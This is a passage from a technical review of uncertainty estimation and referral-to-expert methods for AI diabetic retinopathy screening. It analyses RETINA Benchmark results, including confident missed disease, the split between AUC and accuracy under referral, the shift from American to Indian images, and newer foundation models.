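Missing disease with low uncertainty is the most dangerous error, because the patient never reaches a doctor. Band and colleagues found that the deterministic, rank-1 and mean-field networks made many low-uncertainty errors on images of grades 3 and 4. These were all missed disease, because every image in those grades is positive.

The reported likelihoods indicate how confident the misses are. On a positive image with predicted probability $p$, the negative log-likelihood is $-\ln p$. The deterministic network averages 2.27 on the severe images. A correct diagnosis has $p$ above 50% and so contributes at most 0.69. The 25.6% of images that the network misses must therefore average at least

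$$\frac{2.27 - 0.744 \times 0.69}{0.256} \approx 6.9$$

which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 0.1%. For dropout, the average is 0.33 and the miss rate 13.6%, so its misses average at most 2.4, or a probability of about 9%.

A clinic that referred every eye with a predicted probability of disease between 5% and 95% would refer an eye at 9% but clear one at 0.1%. Sorting by entropy still puts most of the deterministic network's misses in the more uncertain half, because its correct predictions are even closer to certainty. But the clinic would catch those misses only if it set an extremely strict threshold.

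Accuracy can hide confident misses on in-domain images too. As the referral rate rises from 0% to 50%, accuracy rises for all 12 single and ensemble methods, but AUC falls for nine of them. The deep ensemble's accuracy rises from 89.3% to 96.3%, while its AUC falls from 85.1% to 82.0%. This is probably because referral removes diseased eyes with middling probabilities, so confident misses make up a larger share of the diseased eyes that remain.

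Entropy also treats missed disease and false alarms alike. Predictions of 5% and 95% have the same entropy, though missing the disease could lead to a patient losing their sight, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, respond to this by splitting model uncertainty between the possible diagnoses. Their score for a diagnosis is $\sigma^2/(2\mu)$, where $\mu$ is its average predicted probability and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that probability across a Bayesian network's predictions.

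Suppose two photographs have average probabilities of disease of 5% and 95%, and $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points for both. The disease score is 0.025 for the first and 0.0013 for the second, so the first, a possible miss, goes to the expert first. In a test on retinal photographs, ranking by the scores for serious grades reduced a measure of missed serious disease by 34.7% compared with ranking by mutual information. The method can't flag a missed case when all the predictions agree, because $\sigma$ is then close to zero.

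A simpler remedy is to lower the cutoff for a positive diagnosis. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, compared a lower cutoff with referral of uncertain cases on 366 photographs, using a small classifier on top of an existing retinal model. At a cutoff of 20%, the classifier missed no disease but raised 67 false alarms. With the 73 most uncertain photographs referred, it also missed no disease among the rest and raised 14 false alarms.

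Mardhani scores only the photographs that the classifier kept, which makes referral look far better on these numbers. The reported rates imply that 48 of the 73 referred photographs were negative. Including the 14 false alarms, 62 negative photographs went to a human, compared with 67 under the lower cutoff.

The two totals are close because referring every probability between 20% and 80% clears exactly the same patients as a 20% cutoff for a positive diagnosis. Referral can still save money if a second look at a photograph costs less than an appointment. The RETINA Benchmark doesn't compare referral with a lower cutoff, so its referral curves can't show how much more a clinic would gain from referral.

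### Unfamiliar images and wrong diagnoses

Band and colleagues expected a good model to diagnose severe images correctly but with more uncertainty, since it had seen none in training. They tested this by using total entropy to detect the severe images. The score is an AUC, which here is the chance that a random severe image has higher entropy than a random in-domain one.

| Method | Detection AUC, single network | Detection AUC, ensemble of three |
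|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Deterministic | 44.0% | 56.8% |
| Function-space | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Mean-field | 51.3% | 60.4% |
| Rank-1 | 54.5% | 65.6% |
| Radial | 66.8% | 79.7% |

Dropout is worse than guessing at detecting severe images, because it usually assigns lower uncertainty to them than to familiar ones. Yet it has the best referral results. The radial ensemble is the best detector, but its accuracy on severe images is only 54.4%, rising to 58.0% at 50% referral. Across all 12 methods, the correlation between the detection score and accuracy at 50% referral is about -0.9, though the dropout and radial networks account for most of it.

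An earlier finding by Leibig and colleagues helps explain this. With the cut at grade 2, the most uncertain images came mainly from grades 1 and 2, on either side of the boundary. A severe image is far from that boundary, so a network that has learned the signs of disease should classify it with low uncertainty. The radial networks' high entropy makes severe images easy to detect, but it arises because the networks often fail to classify the eye clearly as diseased or not.

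Dropout's 99.5% accuracy assumes that experts see half of the severe images. Because dropout has low entropy on those images, a threshold that refers half of ordinary photographs would probably refer less than half of the severe ones, and so leave more misses. Band and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, a balanced mixture of in-domain and severe images ranked together for referral. Dropout kept its lead there, with an accuracy of 97.0% averaged over all referral rates, compared with 93.1% for the deterministic network and 83.8% for the radial one.

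In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which Rudner co-wrote, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the general argument that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits an image, not whether the image comes from a new source. A network trained on cats and dogs can classify an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence if it shares the features that separate dogs from cats.

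Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and Bayesian networks don't remove this problem. With enough familiar data, the distribution over the weights shrinks towards a single setting and model uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar images still exist. In one of their experiments, a Bayesian classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would be a poor way to decide which images to refer to experts. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that such a detector would reject unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong. In the severity task, it would refer all the severe images, including the 86% that the dropout model diagnoses correctly, and none of the moderate cases that the model misses.

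A clinic may still want to detect photographs that are unsuitable for any retinal model. For this, Leibig and colleagues tried a separate autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild the network's internal description of a retinal image. Everyday photographs produced clearly larger rebuilding errors than retinal images did, but retinal photographs from a different collection produced errors only slightly larger than those from EyePACS.

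## Retinal screening when the images come from another country

The RETINA Benchmark's second task, Country Shift, changes the patients and the cameras instead of the severity of the disease. Countries without widespread screening have few photographs to train on, so a clinic there might use a model trained abroad. Band and colleagues trained networks on all 35,126 American training images from EyePACS and tested them on 2,929 Indian images from the APTOS 2019 collection. The Indian photographs were taken with different equipment and are noisier, with blur and poor lighting. Filos and colleagues had already paired the two collections in 2019.

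### Better AUC, worse referral

All 12 single and ensemble methods have a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the American test images. The deterministic network's AUC, for example, rises from 87.4% to 92.2%. The British National Health Service requires automated screening to reach 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the share of healthy eyes that a system clears). Only the dropout models meet this standard on the American images, while nearly all the methods meet it on the Indian ones.

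Meeting the standard here means only that some cutoff on the predicted probability would achieve both figures. A clinic would need graded Indian photographs to find that cutoff, and a cutoff chosen on American photographs might not work.

The problem appears when cases are referred to an expert based on the networks' uncertainty. The table gives AUC and accuracy on the Indian images that remain after referral.

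| Method | AUC, no referral | AUC, 50% | AUC, 70% | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2% | 91.2% | 67.4% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Dropout ensemble | 94.1% | 86.8% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 94.1% | 94.9% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
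| Mean-field ensemble | 93.2% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

On the Indian images, 10 of the 12 methods have a lower AUC at 70% referral than with no referral. A clinic with only American test data would have had little warning of this, because AUC on American images rises with referral for almost every method. The clinic would probably have picked the dropout ensemble, which is the best method on American images at every reported referral rate. The mean-field ensemble, which holds up best on Indian images, has one of the lowest AUCs on American images (85.4%).

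Band and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty estimates are "no better than random referral". Random referral would leave both AUC and accuracy unchanged on average. Most methods are worse than random by AUC, but all 12 improve accuracy at 50% referral, by only 0.4 percentage points for the dropout ensemble.

The deterministic network gets about 404 of the 2,929 images wrong. Referring 70% of the images at random would leave about 121 of those errors, and referring by entropy leaves 128. The phrase fits this network well. But referring by entropy leaves the deep ensemble with 87 errors, compared with 110 for random referral, and the mean-field ensemble with 53, compared with 114.

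Band and colleagues also describe random estimates as the worst possible, but estimates that are lowest on the model's errors are worse still.

### How accuracy can rise while AUC falls

Ten made-up images are enough to show how the two measures can disagree. Suppose a network gives these probabilities of disease:

- Diseased eyes: 0.01, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.97.
- Healthy eyes: 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04.

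With a cutoff of 0.5, the network correctly classifies four of the seven diseased eyes and all three healthy ones, so its accuracy is 70%. There are 21 ways to pair a diseased eye with a healthy one, and the diseased eye has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUC is 86%.

Referring the five images with scores nearest 0.5 leaves the diseased eyes at 0.01 and 0.97 and the three healthy eyes. The network is right about four of these five, so accuracy rises to 80%. But the diseased eye at 0.01 scores below every healthy eye, so the network misorders three of the six remaining pairs of diseased and healthy eyes, and AUC falls to 50%. Referral removed two errors, but all five referred eyes were among the six diseased eyes that the network had ranked above every healthy one.

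*AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) treats maximising AUC on the accepted cases as a separate problem, with its own score range for referring cases. In this example, referring the three cases with the lowest scores would raise AUC to 100%, but accuracy to only 71%.

Accuracy is more relevant than AUC for a clinic that acts on a fixed cutoff, because the clinic doesn't use the ranking of the remaining cases. But a falling AUC is still a useful warning that some of the model's most confident predictions are wrong.

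### Confident false alarms

The confident error in the example is a missed case, but the confident errors on the Indian images seem to be mostly false alarms. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) reproduced the failure with their own ResNet-50 in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*. The model's AUC on Indian images fell from 0.94 with no referral to 0.91 at 50% referral and 0.82 at 70%.

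They then examined the errors of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, with dropout. Most of the cases it missed had high entropy, so referral would catch them, but many of its false alarms had low entropy. The network classified some healthy Indian eyes as diseased with more confidence than it classified any healthy eye as healthy. A ResNet-50 with dropout showed nearly the same pattern.

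This could explain the deterministic network's AUC of 55.4% at 70% referral. Suppose that all its remaining errors are false alarms, and that it correctly clears a share $s$ of the healthy eyes that remain. A diseased eye then always scores above a cleared eye. If it scores above a falsely diagnosed one half the time,

$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

and $s$ is about 11%. Of the 879 images left, the network would wrongly diagnose disease in 128 and clear only about 16. It would call all the others diseased, correctly. Nearly all of these patients would see an ophthalmologist anyway, and experts would already be checking the other 70% of photographs, so the clinic would save very little expert time. On these assumptions the failure is expensive, but it is much less dangerous than missed disease.

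The deterministic network is also more confident in its errors on images from India. Its average negative log-likelihood on the images it gets wrong is at least 15, compared with between 6 and 11 on American images. A value of 15 means the network gave the correct answer a probability of less than one in a million, though a few extreme errors can raise the average.

Most of the networks have lower entropy on Indian photographs than on American ones. When Band and colleagues used entropy to detect the Indian images, only the mean-field network (51.2%) and its ensemble (52.4%) scored above 50%. Across the 12 methods, this detection score correlates at about 0.96 with AUC at 70% referral. The correlation is strong, although the methods aren't independent, since each ensemble is made of the same networks as the single version.

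On severe disease the relationship ran the other way, so higher uncertainty on unfamiliar images is not a reliable sign of a better model.

### Class mix, tuning and preprocessing

The two collections contain different proportions of the five disease grades, which might have explained the results. Band and colleagues tested this by resampling the Indian images to match the American proportions. The ROC curves improved further and referral worked slightly better, but at high referral rates the networks still did much worse than on American images. This rules out the mix of grades as the main cause. The test doesn't separate the effects of the cameras, the patients, and any difference in how the two countries' experts grade photographs.

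Band and colleagues also repeated the tuning using 733 other Indian images, but only to choose hyperparameter settings, not for training. For the Indian test images, the table shows the area under the AUC referral curve, which is roughly the average AUC over all referral rates.

| Ensemble | Tuned on American images | Tuned on both |
|---|---|---|
| Radial | 76.2% | 95.3% |
| Function-space | 83.2% | 93.8% |
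| Dropout | 79.4% | 86.9% |
| Deterministic (deep ensemble) | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Mean-field | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Rank-1 | 88.3% | 84.4% |

The radial ensemble goes from last place to first, but the new tuning changed both the images and the measure used to choose settings. The original tuning chose the settings with the best AUC, which ignores the cutoff, while the new tuning chose those with the best accuracy across referral rates. The radial ensemble's accuracy on American images also rose, from 74.2% to 87.2%. The original settings were already poor on those images, since calling every American eye healthy would score about 81%. Some of the gain in India therefore probably comes from the new measure and not from tuning on Indian images.

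The rank-1 ensemble got worse on Indian images, in both accuracy and AUC, after tuning that included them. This suggests that choosing among about 32 settings with 733 images is noisy.

Preprocessing also affects performance on the Indian images. Before training, Band and colleagues subtract from each pixel the average colour around it, which evens out the lighting. A slightly milder version, which averages over a wider area, raises the deep ensemble's AUC at 70% referral from 67.4% to 82.2%, but two still milder versions give 51.1% and 63.2%, so there's no simple trend. On American images, the deep ensemble has a slightly higher AUC with the default version than with the slightly milder one (90.3% against 89.2%), so tuning on those images would favour the version that does worse of the two on Indian images.

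### Larger pretrained models

Tran led a follow-up, *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), that tested whether large pretrained models are more reliable. *Plex* evaluated models on 40 datasets of images and text, including the RETINA Benchmark. According to the contribution list, Tran provided the project's vision, led the writing and experiment design, and designed and tuned the Plex models. Band and Rudner led the work on the retinal tasks.

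The largest Plex image model is a vision transformer with about 325 million parameters. It trains first on general images, either ImageNet-21K or a Google web collection called JFT, and then on retinal photographs. Plex adds an efficient form of ensemble, in which the members share one table of weights and each rescales it with its own two vectors. Plex also changes the last layer to represent uncertainty better.

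Pretraining didn't help on American images, and Tran and colleagues suggest this may be because retinal photographs look too different from web images. Plex reached 90.0% accuracy, while the best earlier ensemble, trained only on retinal photographs, reached 91.6%. Plex did better on Indian images, with 88.8% accuracy against 87.6% and about half the negative log-likelihood (0.45 against 0.92).

Referral improved less. With JFT pretraining, Plex had an area under the AUC referral curve of 84.8% on Indian images, compared with 79.5% for the same transformer without the Plex additions and 77.9% for the earlier ensemble. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, Plex scored 78.9%. Every pretrained model in the comparison still became less accurate at some point as the referral rate rose.

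Tran and colleagues describe the 84.8% as better than the state of the art, but the mean-field ensemble had already scored 92.0% on almost the same measure, using three much smaller networks and no Indian images for tuning. The earlier ensemble that Tran and colleagues compare against has scores matching those of Band and colleagues' dropout ensemble, which is best on American images but among the worst at referral in India.

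Srivastava and colleagues pretrained a transformer on unlabelled retinal photographs from America and India, then trained it to diagnose disease from American ones. Its AUC with no referral was 0.95, but the area under its referral curve was only 0.82. The pretraining taught the network to recognise altered copies of the same image, which separated American photographs from Indian ones more than it separated healthy eyes from diseased ones. Other combinations of pretraining and referral rules typically improved performance by more than 10%.

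Other researchers have adopted the task. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), for example, uses the same two collections and grade boundary to test function-space inference.

### Problems with referral curves

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that four research fields study how to detect a model's errors, each with its own measures and baselines. It also criticises the habit of testing only on new kinds of object, because models often fail on familiar categories that look different. Country Shift avoids this problem because its Indian images have the same five grades as the American ones.

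*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) finds that no existing measure that averages over referral rates meets the paper's requirements. This includes the widely used area under the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the cases a model keeps. The proposed replacement, AUGRC, counts errors among the kept cases as a share of all cases.

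In India, raising the deep ensemble's referral rate from 50% to 70% reduces the number of errors that no expert sees from about 111 to 87. The extra referrals are inefficient, though, because they send experts a larger share of the correct diagnoses than of the errors. Accuracy on the remaining images therefore falls from 92.4% to 90.1%.

A count of remaining errors falls even when referral is random, so it needs to be compared with a random baseline. Even with that baseline, it gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight.

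### Retinal models in 2026

By 2026 many researchers were starting from retinal foundation models such as RETFound, which learn from large collections of unlabelled retinal photographs. *RetinaGuard* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.974 for RETFound on a multi-disease screening task, yet classes 229 of its 640 automated decisions (35.8%) as unsafe. That share depends on the paper's definition of unsafe, but it again shows that a high AUC guarantees little about individual decisions. Two networks pretrained on ordinary photographs had a higher average AUC across diseases than RETFound.

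Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In *RetinaGuard* it left calibration error almost unchanged (0.123 before and 0.126 after). In tests that include RETFound, *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) finds that temperature scaling and a related training method barely affect accuracy.

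For a single network with a yes-or-no diagnosis, temperature scaling can't improve the referral curves. It divides every logit by the same positive number, which doesn't change the order of the predictions or which side of 50% each one falls on, so the same images go to the expert and the same errors remain.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, combined more than 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets. It tested six ways of estimating uncertainty on diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, and no method or model was best throughout. For glaucoma, with a general-purpose transformer, averaging predictions over 20 altered copies of each photograph reduced the average error rate across referral rates from 7.8% to 4.2%, compared with ranking by the network's ordinary confidence. But for macular degeneration, with the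 retinal foundation model RETFound-Green, the same method lowered AUC from 0.883 to 0.810.

Jebeli and colleagues also report that computationally intensive methods don't consistently beat simple confidence scores. This is weak evidence against deep ensembles in general, because their ensemble is five versions of the final layer on top of one frozen network. Its members share almost everything they have learned, so their predictions have little room to differ. The test images also come from each dataset's official test set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving to a new country.

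The most consistent results came from conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible diagnoses instead of a probability. For an unclear photograph, the set can contain both "healthy" and "diseased", and a clinic could refer those patients. The method uses graded photographs to work out how large the sets must be to contain the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Jebeli and colleagues used a random fifth of the test images for this step and came close to the chosen rate across diseases and models. The rate is guaranteed only on average over all patients, so the error rate can be higher among diseased eyes. The guarantee also requires new photographs to resemble the graded ones, so a clinic in India would need graded Indian photographs, and newly graded ones if it changed its cameras.
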